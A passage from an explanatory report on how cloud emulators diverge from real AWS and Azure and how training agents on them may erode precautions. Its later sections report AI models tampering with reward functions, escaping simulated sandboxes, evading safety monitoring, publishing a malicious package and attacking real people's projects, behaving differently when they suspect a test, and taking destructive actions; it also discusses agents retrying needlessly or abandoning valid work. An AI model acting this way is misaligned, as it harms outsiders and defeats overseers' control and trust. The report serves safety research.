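It protects even less when a program doesn't read the replies. Azurite accepted a request to create a file from a malformed web address, where Azure returns error 400. An agent might write a script that copies each picture to a new place and then deletes the original. If the script never checks whether the copy worked, a malformed address on Azure leads to a refused copy followed by a successful deletion, and the picture is gone. On the emulator, the same script would receive a success message for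 both steps. (Microsoft still lists creating a file from a web address among the features that Azurite doesn't support, or supports only in part.)

Some refusals also depend on the customer's own settings. Where an emulator skips a permission check, the real service will stop the agent only if the agent lacks the permission. An agent with administrator rights could make a private bucket public on both the emulator and the real service.

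Finally, an agent has to know how to use the information in a refusal. "DependencyViolation" means that something still relies on the network. A human operator would probably find out what it is before going further. An agent that has never met the error might remove whatever stands in the way, and on a real account each removal would change real infrastructure. None of these studies tested how agents react to such errors.

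#### Stricter

An emulator that is too strict mostly wastes effort. For example, LocalStack rejected a valid request to set up an S3 inventory report because it misapplied the rules about regions. An agent trained on this behavior would learn to avoid a call that works, which would make the agent less capable but not dangerous.

The exception is when the emulator doesn't support a precaution. When Mazhar and colleagues ran their tests, LocalStack hadn't implemented DynamoDB's *Create_Backup*, so every attempt to back up a table failed. During training, an agent that tried to take a backup before a risky change would waste a call, while an agent that didn't try would finish sooner. Training on an overly strict emulator could therefore make agents careless in the same way that people usually blame on lax emulators.

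#### Success without the effect

In this direction, neither system returns an error, so nothing on the real service alerts the agent to the difference. How much this matters depends on which system does more. With *Container_Restore*, Azure does more than Azurite, so the unexpected behavior is welcome.

DynamoDB lets a customer name a field that holds each record's expiry time, and it deletes records after that time. LocalStack's *DynamoDB* page lists the call that sets this up as implemented, but LocalStack removes expired records only if the user also switches on a separate worker, which runs every 60 minutes. If an agent mistakenly names the field that holds the date each order was placed, all recent orders count as expired. AWS accepts the call because it is valid and starts deleting the orders in the background, while LocalStack with its default settings keeps them.

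Discrepancies like this one are probably the most dangerous for an infrastructure agent. They are also the hardest to count, because neither comparing replies nor checking the stored data straight after the call can detect them. The seven silent cases are only those that the researchers' checks could detect.

### What the study leaves out

The study covers two emulators and five services that store files, messages or records. It doesn't cover virtual servers, networks or account permissions, which make up much of an infrastructure agent's work. For those, the published evidence is mostly single cases such as DeleteVpc and the 12 traces described earlier. These resources depend on each other more than stored files do, so there may be more discrepancies, but no one has measured this on the same scale.

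Mazhar and colleagues also left out performance and fault tolerance, on the grounds that nobody expects a local emulator to reproduce them, and they didn't test network timeouts. They counted slow deletion only because it changes the reply to the next call. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026), which tested banking software on emulated AWS services, notes that Moto doesn't model the services' delays or throttling (refusing calls that arrive too fast). A count that included timing would be higher than 37%. Mazhar and colleagues don't claim to have found every discrepancy, and they advise readers to trust the overall trend more than the exact number.

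### Fixes since then

Mazhar and colleagues tested emulators from before 2025 and found ten bugs. By publication, the developers had confirmed six and fixed five.

Some of the other cases have changed too. Azurite no longer answers unimplemented calls with the error 500 described earlier, which made the SDK retry four times needlessly. LocalStack now lists *CreateBackup* and the call that restores a table from a backup as implemented. It covers 47 of DynamoDB's 58 calls, and the 11 missing ones include exporting and importing tables. Because so many certified calls turned out to behave differently from the real service, the "implemented" label doesn't guarantee that a restored table contains the right records.

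Restoring containers is still a weak point because Azurite doesn't fully support soft delete. Its documentation doesn't specify whether restoring a deleted container still produces an empty one, but a team could check in a minute by uploading a file, deleting the container and restoring it. Azure can also keep a read-only copy of an account's files in another region, whereas Azurite is documented to allow programs to write to that copy.

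Nobody is likely to fix the free edition of LocalStack that the researchers studied, because its public repository was archived on 23 March 2026 (Shigeoka, 2026, *Picking an OSS Alternative After LocalStack Was Archived*).

### Newer scores for DynamoDB

The best recent measurements cover only DynamoDB. Hicks's *Building a DynamoDB conformance suite* describes public tests that first run against the real service. AWS's responses become the expected answers, and an emulator passes a test only if it gives the same answer. The tests are rerun against AWS every week in case its behaviour changes.

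In the first results, from April 2026, LocalStack passed 489 of 526 tests (93%) and DynamoDB Local, AWS's own emulator, passed 484 (92%). Of DynamoDB Local's 42 failures, 30 concerned the wording of errors or the order in which it checks a request. The other 12 affect what a program can do. They include all eight tests of tagging, so an agent couldn't properly practise labelling its tables. DynamoDB Local also let an insert command overwrite an existing record, which AWS refuses to do.

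These pass rates can't be compared directly with the 51% of DynamoDB APIs that Mazhar and colleagues found discrepant, because a single failing case makes an API discrepant, however many others succeed. If each of DynamoDB's 58 APIs had 12 tests and half the APIs failed one test each, about 96% of the tests would pass, but 50% of the APIs would be discrepant.

Hicks, in *How close is your DynamoDB emulator to AWS?*, reports a larger run from 26 May 2026, with 684 tests and eight emulators:

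| Emulator | Everyday calls | Error wording, limits and other fine points |
|---|---|---|
| LocalStack | 98.6% | 68.7% |
| DynamoDB Local | 97.7% | 69.2% |

The two are so similar because LocalStack was running DynamoDB Local internally. Either would be a good imitation for an agent that makes ordinary, correct calls. But agents in training make many incorrect calls and learn from the errors, so the weaker column matters more to them than to most developers. If only the wording of an error differs, a language model should usually cope, but if the emulator reports a different fault first, the agent may learn to fix faults in an order that doesn't help on AWS.

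A program can ask DynamoDB to include certain size statistics in its reply to a write. Four of the eight emulators, including DynamoDB Local and LocalStack, accepted this request but left out the statistics without returning an error.

Hicks also develops one of the competing emulators, Dynoxide, which passed every test in April. Other people can check the results because the tests are public and have to pass on AWS first, but Hicks's choice of what to test could still favour Dynoxide. ExtendDB also ranks near the top. AWS (2026) released it in May and recommends it for high-fidelity local development. It stores its data in PostgreSQL, an ordinary database.

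An emulator's score can depend heavily on who writes the tests. Floci's reported score on its own tests is perfect, but it scored about 61% on Hicks's suite in late April. By the end of May, its score on that suite had risen to the low 90s, which suggests that a public comparison with the real service helps developers find and fix discrepancies quickly.

It also means that any score goes out of date quickly. LocalStack has since replaced DynamoDB Local with its own engine, so the May figures no longer describe its default behaviour. According to Quarkus, a Java project that interviewed Floci's developers, Floci is settling into two releases a month for each of its emulators. A team planning to train on one of these emulators would have to run the suite on the exact version it will use.

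## Which consequences do emulators leave out, and how could that make an agent careless?

An emulator can answer every call exactly as the real service would and still leave out the call's consequences. When a program deletes an SQS queue, AWS replies with code 200 and an empty body, whatever the queue contained. If a live shop's queue held unprocessed orders, customers will later ask what happened to them. An emulator has no customers, so the agent sees only the reply.

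In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort the differences between simulation and reality into four kinds: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds, and what earns a reward. Most of the consequences that emulators omit are of the last two kinds. Permissions, waits and rate limits change how the environment responds, so an agent trained without them will usually get an error when it encounters them in a real account. Charges, lost data and harm to other people usually produce no error, so only the reward could teach an agent to avoid them.

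### Permissions

AWS's permission system, identity and access management (IAM), denies every request by default and allows it only if the customer's policies permit every part of it. LocalStack lets anyone use all its APIs without authentication unless the user starts it with the setting ENFORCE_IAM=1, according to LocalStack's *IAM Policy Enforcement*. An agent that supplies no particular credentials acts as the root user, who can do anything in the account, according to LocalStack's *Identity and Access Management (IAM)*. The agent can still write and attach policies, but they have no effect on its requests. By default, AWSim, another AWS emulator, also accepts policies without evaluating them, according to AWSim's *IAM Policy Enforcement*.

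In a demonstration by LocalStack, Claude Code built a system that counts the words in an uploaded file and sends the result to a queue. The role it wrote for the function lacked permission to send messages. LocalStack's staff had switched on permission enforcement, so the function read the file and counted the words, then failed with "AccessDenied". The agent added permission to send to that one queue, and the system worked. With enforcement off, the first version would have worked in the emulator, and a verifier would have passed a system that fails on AWS.

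If an emulator doesn't enforce permissions, an agent gets the same reward for a narrow policy, a policy that allows everything, and no policy, so training gives it no reason to get permissions right. When the agent moves to AWS and gets its first "AccessDenied", it could then allow everything because that is the quickest way to clear the error. LocalStack believes that models already tend to do this because they have seen so many overly permissive examples, but it gives no measurements.

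When an emulator enforces permissions, a policy that is too narrow causes a failure, but one that allows everything never does. An agent rewarded for a working system therefore has a reason to choose the widest policy available. A wide policy is dangerous because an intruder or a faulty program could misuse it, but a rollout normally contains neither. Enforcement could even reinforce broad permissions more than no enforcement would, unless the verifier also checks how much each policy allows. Training in a real account has the same problem.

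### Waiting

Creating a database or a cluster of servers on AWS takes time, and a program has to handle the period when the resource exists but isn't ready. Moto's *State Transitions* explains that because Moto creates no servers, a resource can be ready immediately, which makes it impossible to test code that waits.

According to Moto's *Supported Models for State Transitions*, database queries in Athena and restorations of archived S3 files change state immediately by default. Other resources change state when a program requests their status. A DAX cluster, which speeds up reads from DynamoDB, changes state after four requests by default.

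An agent trained on Moto could learn to check a cluster's status several times in a row without pausing, because on Moto the checks themselves make the cluster ready. On AWS they have no effect on the cluster, so the agent would see "creating" each time and might conclude that something had gone wrong. If it then deleted the cluster and started again, it would have to wait even longer.

Emulators that leave out waits could teach an agent to delete and recreate resources instead of repairing them. Suppose the web shop's "orders" queue has filled up with messages that keep failing. To repair it, the agent would have to read some of the messages, find the fault and change the worker program or the queue's settings. Deleting and recreating the queue takes only two calls. SQS requires a 60-second wait between them, but LocalStack's *Configuration* lists the error for recreating a queue too soon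 as off by default, so on LocalStack the agent gets an empty queue immediately.

On AWS, the shop would have no working queue for at least a minute. AWS also warns that a request to add a message during that time might succeed, but that the message then disappears along with the queue. The shop could confirm a customer's order and lose it a few seconds later. An agent that learned on LocalStack that recreating a queue is a quick fix would not have encountered either problem.

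DynamoDB Local creates, changes and deletes tables immediately and always reports their status as "ACTIVE", according to AWS's *DynamoDB local usage notes*. An option adds delays, but currently only for secondary indexes, which let programs look up records by other fields.

Some emulators do include delays. By default, LocalStack delays its replies for Kinesis, a data-streaming service, by half a second to imitate a live call. It also waits 60 seconds before copying a changed file from an S3 Files file system to its bucket, as AWS does. A team therefore needs to look up which delays an emulator includes for each service its tasks use.

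### Rate limits and charges

Rate limits are similarly uneven. LocalStack enforces AWS's limits on Kinesis by default and caps Lambda at 1,000 simultaneous executions. For DynamoDB, its configuration page offers only a setting that returns throughput errors at random, with a default probability of zero. In DynamoDB Local, only the computer's speed limits reads and writes.

Suppose an agent has to correct every price in a shop's large product table. On either DynamoDB emulator, the best method is to send the changes as fast as possible. If the table had a fixed capacity on AWS, this method would make AWS start rejecting requests, possibly including some from the shop's website, which uses the same table. The agent would notice its own errors and could slow down, but it might not notice that customers were getting errors too.

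Stripe's sandboxes have a lower overall rate limit than live mode, so an agent trained in one might work more slowly than it needs to in live mode. But Stripe also limits most individual endpoints to 25 requests per second, so an agent that repeatedly sends the same kind of request would gain little from live mode's higher overall limit.

Emulator documentation presents the absence of charges as a benefit. AWS's *Setting up DynamoDB local (downloadable version)* mentions savings on throughput, storage and data transfer. But without charges, an agent has no reason to choose a sensible capacity for a table. A program that creates a table with reserved capacity must state how many reads and writes the table should handle. AWS notes that DynamoDB Local requires these numbers but accepts any values and ignores them. An agent that reserves a hundred times what the shop needs therefore earns the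 same reward as one that works out the right amount.

DynamoDB Local also always returns an empty summary of how a table is billed. An agent that checked this before making a change would learn nothing from the call, so training could teach it to stop checking.

LocalStack gives the example of an agent that creates a new bucket each time it retries a failed upload. The extra buckets disappear at an emulator's next reset but remain in a real account, where the same habit with databases or servers could become expensive.

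A real account would not correct this by itself, because the reply to a creation call normally contains no price and the billing data arrive long after most rollouts have ended. Liu and colleagues argue that agents typically learn to maximise accuracy and ignore drawbacks such as latency, because the simulated reward leaves them out. They mainly propose a research agenda and don't test infrastructure agents, but the point holds wherever the training takes place, since an agent can't learn to avoid a charge that never affects its score.

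### Permanent loss

By default, LocalStack discards everything it has stored when it restarts, so nothing an agent deletes in one attempt is ever needed again.

An emulator can leave out much of what happens when an agent deletes an encryption key. AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) stores keys that customers use to encrypt their files and databases. Deleting a key generally makes everything encrypted under it permanently unreadable. AWS therefore requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before deletion, and recommends disabling the key instead if the customer isn't sure. It also advises finding out how the key has been used, because KMS keeps no record of what each key has encrypted.

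In a rollout that lasts a few minutes, an agent asked to remove an old key schedules the deletion, gets a success message and receives its reward. The loss would come at least a week later, when the waiting period ends, on AWS as well as on a perfect emulator. AWS does give an earlier warning, because programs can't use a key while it is waiting for deletion, and customers can set an alarm for attempts to use it. In an emulator that contains only the agent's own task, no other program needs the key, so nothing sets off the alarm.

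Some emulators also lack the safeguards that an agent should use before a risky change. DynamoDB Local doesn't support point-in-time recovery, which lets customers restore a table to an earlier state. An agent that tries to turn it on gets no benefit, like the agent in the previous section that tried to take a backup.

Data can also expire without anyone deleting it. SQS discards messages after a retention period, but LocalStack leaves this feature off by default. An agent that sets failed orders aside to examine later would always find them on LocalStack, but on AWS they could expire before it returns.

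Emulators can reproduce protections against loss. LocalStack's *Blob Storage* describes an emulator of Azure's file storage that lets customers set a retention policy. The emulator then blocks attempts to overwrite or delete a protected file and returns an error that names the policy. Azurite, another emulator, doesn't fully support such policies. An agent could learn from LocalStack's emulator that some deletions are forbidden, but it wouldn't learn why losing an unprotected file matters.

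### Other people

LocalStack advertises that each user works in a separate copy. On a shared AWS account, one person who resets a table can break everyone else's work. But an agent that always works alone has no reason to learn that a resource it didn't create may belong to someone else.

In the repair job described earlier, cutting the queue's visibility timeout to 4 seconds was safe only because nobody else was using the queue. On a live queue, SQS would have redelivered any order that took a worker more than 4 seconds to process, and the shop could have handled some orders twice. The agent restored the setting afterwards, but that would not have undone any duplicate processing.

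Some errors on AWS are signs that someone else is using the same resources. For example, DynamoDB returns a conflict error when two programs try to change the same record in conflicting transactions. AWS notes that DynamoDB Local never returns this error. An agent trained on the emulator might not know how to respond to the error, or might not realise that it means another program is at work.

Other users can also be invisible on the real service. Some KMS keys are pairs: a public key that people can download to encrypt messages, and a private key that decrypts them. According to AWS, if someone schedules the deletion of such a key, people with the public half can keep encrypting without any warning. Once the private half is gone, nobody can read their messages. Alarms can't detect this use because it happens outside KMS. The recommended precaution is to search the account's logs for downloads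 of the public key. On a freshly started emulator, the search would always find nothing, so it would look like a waste of time.

### What a check is worth

The argument that these omissions make agents careless depends on how the cost of a precaution compares with its benefit. Suppose an agent is about to delete a queue and can first make a precautionary check, such as looking for messages. The check costs *c*, the agent has chosen the wrong queue with probability *p*, and deleting the wrong queue causes a loss *L*. If the check always catches the mistake, it is worth

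*pL* − *c*

on average. For illustration, let *p* be 0.02 and *c* be 0.05, with a reward of 1 for completing the task:

| Situation | *L* | Average result without the check | Average result with the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live account, serious damage | 100 | −1.00 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Practice, where a wrong deletion only forfeits the reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| Practice, where the verifier misses the damage | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

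The same check is well worth making in the live account but not in either kind of practice. With these numbers, it breaks even when *L* is 2.5, so a verifier would have to subtract two and a half times the task's reward for a wrong deletion. A verifier that compares the whole state and gives zero for any unexplained change only cancels the reward, so the agent could still be better off without the check.

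The probability matters as much as the loss. If the emulator contains only the queue that the agent is supposed to delete, *p* is zero and the check is worth −0.05 no matter how severe the penalty is.

The weakest part of the argument is *c*. A check uses tokens and time, and it brings the agent closer to any limit on the number of turns. If the training penalises long attempts or the turn limit is tight, *c* is significant. Otherwise it may be close to zero. Some checks also help with the task, since an agent that lists the shop's queues is more likely to find the right name. The checks an agent is most likely to drop are therefore those that only protect things the task doesn't mention, such as looking for other users of a key.

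An agent could become careless and still show only a small sim-to-real gap, which Liu and colleagues define as an agent's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in reality. Suppose the measure is the share of tasks completed, and wrong deletions count as failures in the real account but the verifier misses them in simulation. An agent that never checks would score 1.00 in simulation and 0.98 in reality. The gap is only 0.02, but in the example's live account the agent causes an average loss of 2 per task, twice what the task is worth.

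### How training would treat the check

Suppose the reward formula from the first section is used to compare 16 attempts at the same task, and the agent makes the check in 8 of them and skips it in the other 8. All 16 attempts complete the task, and the verifier would not detect any damage.

The attempts with the check earn 0.95 and the others earn 1. The average is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so each attempt with the check gets a signal of −1 and each attempt without it gets +1. Training therefore makes the check less likely. When the rewards differ only because of the check, dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny penalty into a full-sized signal. If the penalty were 0.001 instead of 0.05, the signals would be practically the same.

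In most groups, some attempts also fail for unrelated reasons, which makes the disadvantage of checking matter much less. If a quarter of the attempts fail both with and without the check, a successful attempt gets about +0.52 with it and +0.63 without it. Training still pushes the agent towards skipping the check, but more slowly.

A large penalty may not reverse this. Suppose the verifier detects every wrong deletion and subtracts 100. With *p* at 0.02, about 85% of the groups still contain no accident among the 8 attempts that skip the check, and training discourages the check as before. When one attempt causes an accident, it gets a signal of −3.87. That is the lowest signal an attempt can get in a group of 16, so raising the penalty to a million would change almost nothing. Over many groups, the average signal is about +0.8 for skipping the check and −0.8 for making it, even though making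 it raises the average reward by 1.95.

That result assumes the attempts differ in no other way. If a quarter of them fail for unrelated reasons, the two effects nearly cancel. A training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation would follow the averages in the table and favour the check. This arithmetic uses invented numbers, but it suggests that adding a severe penalty for rare accidents may do less than a designer expects.

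If checks carry no penalty and the verifier doesn't detect the damage, every attempt in the example earns a reward of 1, so the training signal is zero for all of them. Training then neither discourages nor encourages checking, and an agent that already checked before training may well continue to do so.

### Would earlier caution survive?

An infrastructure agent is usually built on a model that has already had a lot of other training, some of it meant to make the model careful. The model might remain careful after training on an emulator.

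The repair job gives this objection some anecdotal support. Claude Code knew it was working on LocalStack, where mistakes do no real damage. According to LocalStack, it still used a second tool to confirm permission enforcement was on. Without being asked, it also re-sent a message the system had already processed, to check that no duplicate appeared. But both checks helped the agent show that its repair worked, and neither protected anything unrelated to the task. The job also involved no training, so we can't tell from it whether training would have weakened these habits.

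The formula partly supports the objection. If all 16 attempts in a group make the check, the check has no effect on the signals, because there is no attempt without it to compare against. If the agent makes the check 99% of the time, about 85% of groups contain no attempt that skips it, so a strong habit would erode slowly at first. But once an attempt skips the check and gets a slightly higher reward, training makes skipping more likely, and later groups contain more attempts that skip it.

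If the objection is right, the share of attempts that include a precautionary check should stay level throughout training. Otherwise, the share may stay level for a while and then fall, so a short training run could look reassuring either way. The fall would probably come soonest for the checks that take the most calls.

### Can the agent tell where it is?

LocalStack tells developers that their code "doesn't know the difference" between the emulator and AWS. That may be true of ordinary code, but a language model that reads the replies has plenty of clues. The following come from LocalStack's *Credentials* and its configuration and IAM pages:

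| Clue | LocalStack, by default | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Address | localhost.localstack.cloud, port 4566 | An address ending in amazonaws.com |
| Account number | 000000000000 | The customer's own 12-digit number |
| Start of the access key | LSIA or LKIA, or a word such as "test" | ASIA or AKIA |
| Reply headers | "x-localstack", with the version number | No such header |

Azurite is just as easy to recognise. Its default account is called "devstoreaccount1", and Microsoft publishes the account's key.

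An agent that recognises these clues could be careless on the emulator and careful in a real account, so tests on the emulator would make it look more dangerous than it is. Researchers could find out by changing only the clues, for example by giving the same emulator a realistic account number and address. An agent that relies on the clues should then make more checks.

There is reason to doubt that an agent would distinguish an emulator from the real service in a way that protects anyone. An agent that trains only on an emulator sees the same clues in every attempt, so training doesn't reward it for telling the two apart. It would have to know from elsewhere that an account number of twelve zeros indicates an emulator. A large model may well know this, since LocalStack's documentation is public, but it would also have to act on that knowledge.

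A local address can also mislead an agent, because some companies send their programs' AWS calls through one, for example to record them. An agent that treats a local address as a sign of practice could then be careless with live data. A real account set aside for training lacks such clues, because its account number and address are ordinary. Skipping checks there would earn the same reward as on an emulator, but the agent would have nothing to help it limit the habit to practice.

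An agent could instead behave more carefully when it suspects a test, in which case an emulator would make it look safer than it is. Changing the clues that it is in an emulator should reveal this too, but the agent would make fewer checks in the realistic version rather than more.

### Could an emulator make an agent too careful?

Emulators also return errors that the real service would not and, as the previous section showed, are often stricter. An agent trained on one could learn to retry needlessly or give up too easily.

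LocalStack has a setting that makes DynamoDB calls fail at random with an error that normally means the program has exceeded the table's capacity. If a tester sets the probability to 0.2, sending fewer requests doesn't prevent the errors, and an immediate retry succeeds 80% of the time, so the agent learns to retry immediately. On AWS, the same error usually means that the agent should slow down, and immediate retries would make the overload worse.

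Liu and colleagues recommend exposing agents to timeouts and other temporary failures during training and rewarding those that recover and complete the task. This is sensible for faults that go away by themselves. But if the training includes few permanent errors, the agent may learn to keep repeating calls that AWS will always refuse, for instance because the agent lacks permission.

An agent could become timid if the emulator rejects valid requests. If valid deletions often fail, for example, the agent may learn to leave old resources in place or hand the work back to the user.

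If this is the main effect, agents trained on emulators should repeat more calls in real accounts and leave more tasks unfinished, without making more wrong deletions. If omitted consequences matter more, the agents should finish their tasks as usual but make fewer checks before deleting things, and so make more wrong deletions. An agent could both retry needlessly and skip checks, because it learns from the particular calls it has met. For example, it might retry DynamoDB writes too often but delete a queue without checking whether it holds messages. An experiment would therefore have to count needless retries and missing checks separately.

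## Do agents carry habits from emulators into real accounts?

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one on a lax emulator and the other on a strict one, and then have both work in a real account that contains things worth protecting. If the copy trained on the lax emulator made fewer checks there, or deleted the wrong things more often, the difference between the emulators would be the likely cause. A third copy with no emulator training would show whether the lax emulator had reduced care or the strict one had increased it.

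Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this. Sizzing trained a model on an emulator but published no comparison with real AWS, and Rong and colleagues both trained and tested their agent in real accounts. The available evidence is indirect and comes from other kinds of tools, cybersecurity exercises, and tests that are themselves simulations.

Research on defending computer networks comes closer to the right design. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes an agent that trains in a simulator and then has to defend the target network. In most of the earlier work it reviews, agents never ran outside the simulator, often because the simulator was too abstract for them to transfer. *ARENA* (2026) proposes keeping the attacker the same and varying the environment to measure how well a defending agent transfers. A study of emulators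 could similarly keep the tasks fixed and vary how strict the emulator is.

### A small gap can hide a bad habit

As the previous section showed, an agent can become careless and still have only a small sim-to-real gap. Liu and colleagues define this gap as the agent's score in simulation minus its score in reality. Their definition doesn't specify what the score measures, but the obvious choice is the share of tasks completed.

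Suppose each task includes one deletion, the agent picks the wrong resource 2% of the time, and a check always catches the mistake. The other figures below are also invented:

| | Trained on a lax emulator | Trained on a strict emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed on the emulator | 92% | 88% |
| Tasks completed in the real account | 90% | 86% |
| Gap in tasks completed | 2 points | 2 points |
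| Deletions without a check, on the emulator | 70% | 20% |
| Deletions without a check, in the real account | 70% | 20% |
| Gap in unchecked deletions | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong deletions per 1,000 real tasks | 14 | 4 |

The two agents complete about the same number of tasks in real accounts, with the one trained on the lax emulator slightly ahead. However, that agent also makes three and a half times as many wrong deletions as the other.

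Switching to a safety measure still doesn't reveal a habit that carries over fully from the emulator to the real account. The careless agent skips the check equally often in both, so its gap on that measure is zero. To find the habit, a researcher has to compare two agents in the same real account.

### When tools misbehave

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement of how tool-using agents cope with realistic conditions, but it covers a different problem. It took 199 tasks from existing benchmarks, each requiring a single step with the right tool, and altered them in 22 ways, most modelled on faults that developers had reported in real agent software. It then tested 21 models on the original and altered versions.

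| What they altered | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | A typing error in the user's request | Less than 5 points |
| Which tools are on offer | A second tool with the same name but the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 points |
| What happens when a tool runs | The first call returns a timeout or a rate-limit error | About 30 points |
| The information for choosing between tools | A more expensive tool has a name that suggests it is cheap | About 40 points |

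Twenty of the models are open, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the other is OpenAI's o4-mini, which is now old. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest current agents. Within this range, size didn't reliably help. In one family, the loss from runtime errors rose from 30 points for the 8-billion-parameter model to 40 points for the 32-billion-parameter one.

The training method made more difference. Zhou and colleagues compared two models built on the same 3-billion-parameter base, neither of which had practised on altered tasks. When tools returned errors, the model trained by imitation lost 58 points and the one trained by reinforcement lost 32. How a model is trained can therefore affect how it reacts to errors it didn't see in training. The worry about emulators depends on such an effect, though the habit here is retrying a call rather than checking before a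 deletion.

The benchmark scores whether the agent calls the right tool. It doesn't measure harm, and no call can damage anything. After a runtime error, an agent gets full marks for calling the right tool again and none for giving up, even if the error meant that the service refused permission (code 401 or 403). On AWS, a missing permission stays missing until somebody grants it, so an agent that stops and tells the user may be doing the right thing. For one of the 3-billion-parameter models, 47% of the failures after runtime errors were text replies with no tool call, some of which might have been sensible in a real account.

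The losses also don't predict how much worse an agent will do in real use, because the test makes the first call fail every time. If only 1% of first calls failed, a 30-point loss would lower overall accuracy by about 0.3 points. The "real" side of the comparison is still a benchmark with faults added, so *AgentRobustBench* estimates a sim-to-real gap without using a real service.

### What flawed training environments can teach

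An experiment by Anthropic comes closer to the direct test. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company trained a large model on 80 of its own reinforcement-learning environments that it knew were open to reward hacking, or cheating. The company then tested the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where another language model supplied the results of every call.

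The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to outsiders. It also tampered with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity exercises.

This is good evidence that a flawed environment can change an agent's behaviour elsewhere, because the starting model was the same and the bad behaviour appeared in exercises it hadn't trained on. A lax emulator can have a similar flaw if its verifier misses damage such as a deleted queue.

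But Anthropic chose environments in which models could cheat, while an agent on a lax emulator usually does what the task says and merely skips a precaution. The final tests were also simulations, so they don't show what the model would do in a real account. Anthropic compared the trained model with the untrained one, but a copy trained for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would show how much of the change came from the flaws and how much from the additional training.

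The habit may also depend on the setting. The model appeared well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader. A customer's cloud account normally has no grader either, so an agent that detects this may behave well there, but the habit could still carry over if the agent treats any assigned task as something to score well on.

During a month-long freeze in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It suspects that the flaws it failed to remove may have contributed to several incidents that year in which its models attacked real systems.

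### Does it matter whether the agent thinks it is practising?

The previous section noted that an agent might be careless on an emulator but careful in a real account. Those incidents are relevant because agents given a practice exercise ended up on the real internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In each incident, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and asked it to break into a fictional company's machine to find a hidden piece of text. A misconfiguration had in fact given the model internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic's first explanation was that the models had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise.

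Failure to recognize the real setting does not seem to fully explain the attack. In a later assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, changing only the clues about whether the setting was real, such as the details of security certificates. At the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

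So the clues changed what the model wrote about its situation but had little effect on what it did. Anthropic also showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning and says its earlier claims about what the model believed were too strong.

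Telling Mythos 5 directly that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica worked better than giving it clues. With one line to that effect in a tool result, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. An infrastructure agent might make forty calls after reading its instructions, so a warning at the start of the task could be much less effective by the time the agent deletes something.

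The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. It had deliberately given its agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project while calling the people involved "personas".

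Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed that case with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

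These results suggest that an agent may not confine careless habits to practice. Mythos 5 could often recognise a real setting when asked, but still acted as if it were practising. Other models did better. An internal Anthropic research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, though it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from the same transcript.

There is also evidence in the other direction, that models behave better when they suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and the newer Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of samples.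 The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. A low rate of reckless actions on an emulator could also be partly due to the agent recognising a test.

All of this evidence comes from cyberattack exercises, in which the task tells the agent to break into something. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and after scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, it found no further incidents as severe as its four. (The fourth, from January 2026, came to light after the first announcement.) The replays also used simulated tools, so the agents weren't acting on real systems even in the runs with strong signs that they were.

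The incidents also don't show that practice environments created the habit. Anthropic looked in its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but didn't become more frequent as training went on, which is evidence against the environments directly rewarding it.

### Tests of destructive actions

AI companies also test whether their agents destroy things while doing ordinary work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a company's report on a model's tests and risks) includes an evaluation of destructive actions on a synthetic backend, an imitation of the systems behind a service. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, gives failure rates for destructive actions of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's system card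 for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as those that lose data, in realistic browsing and computer tasks.

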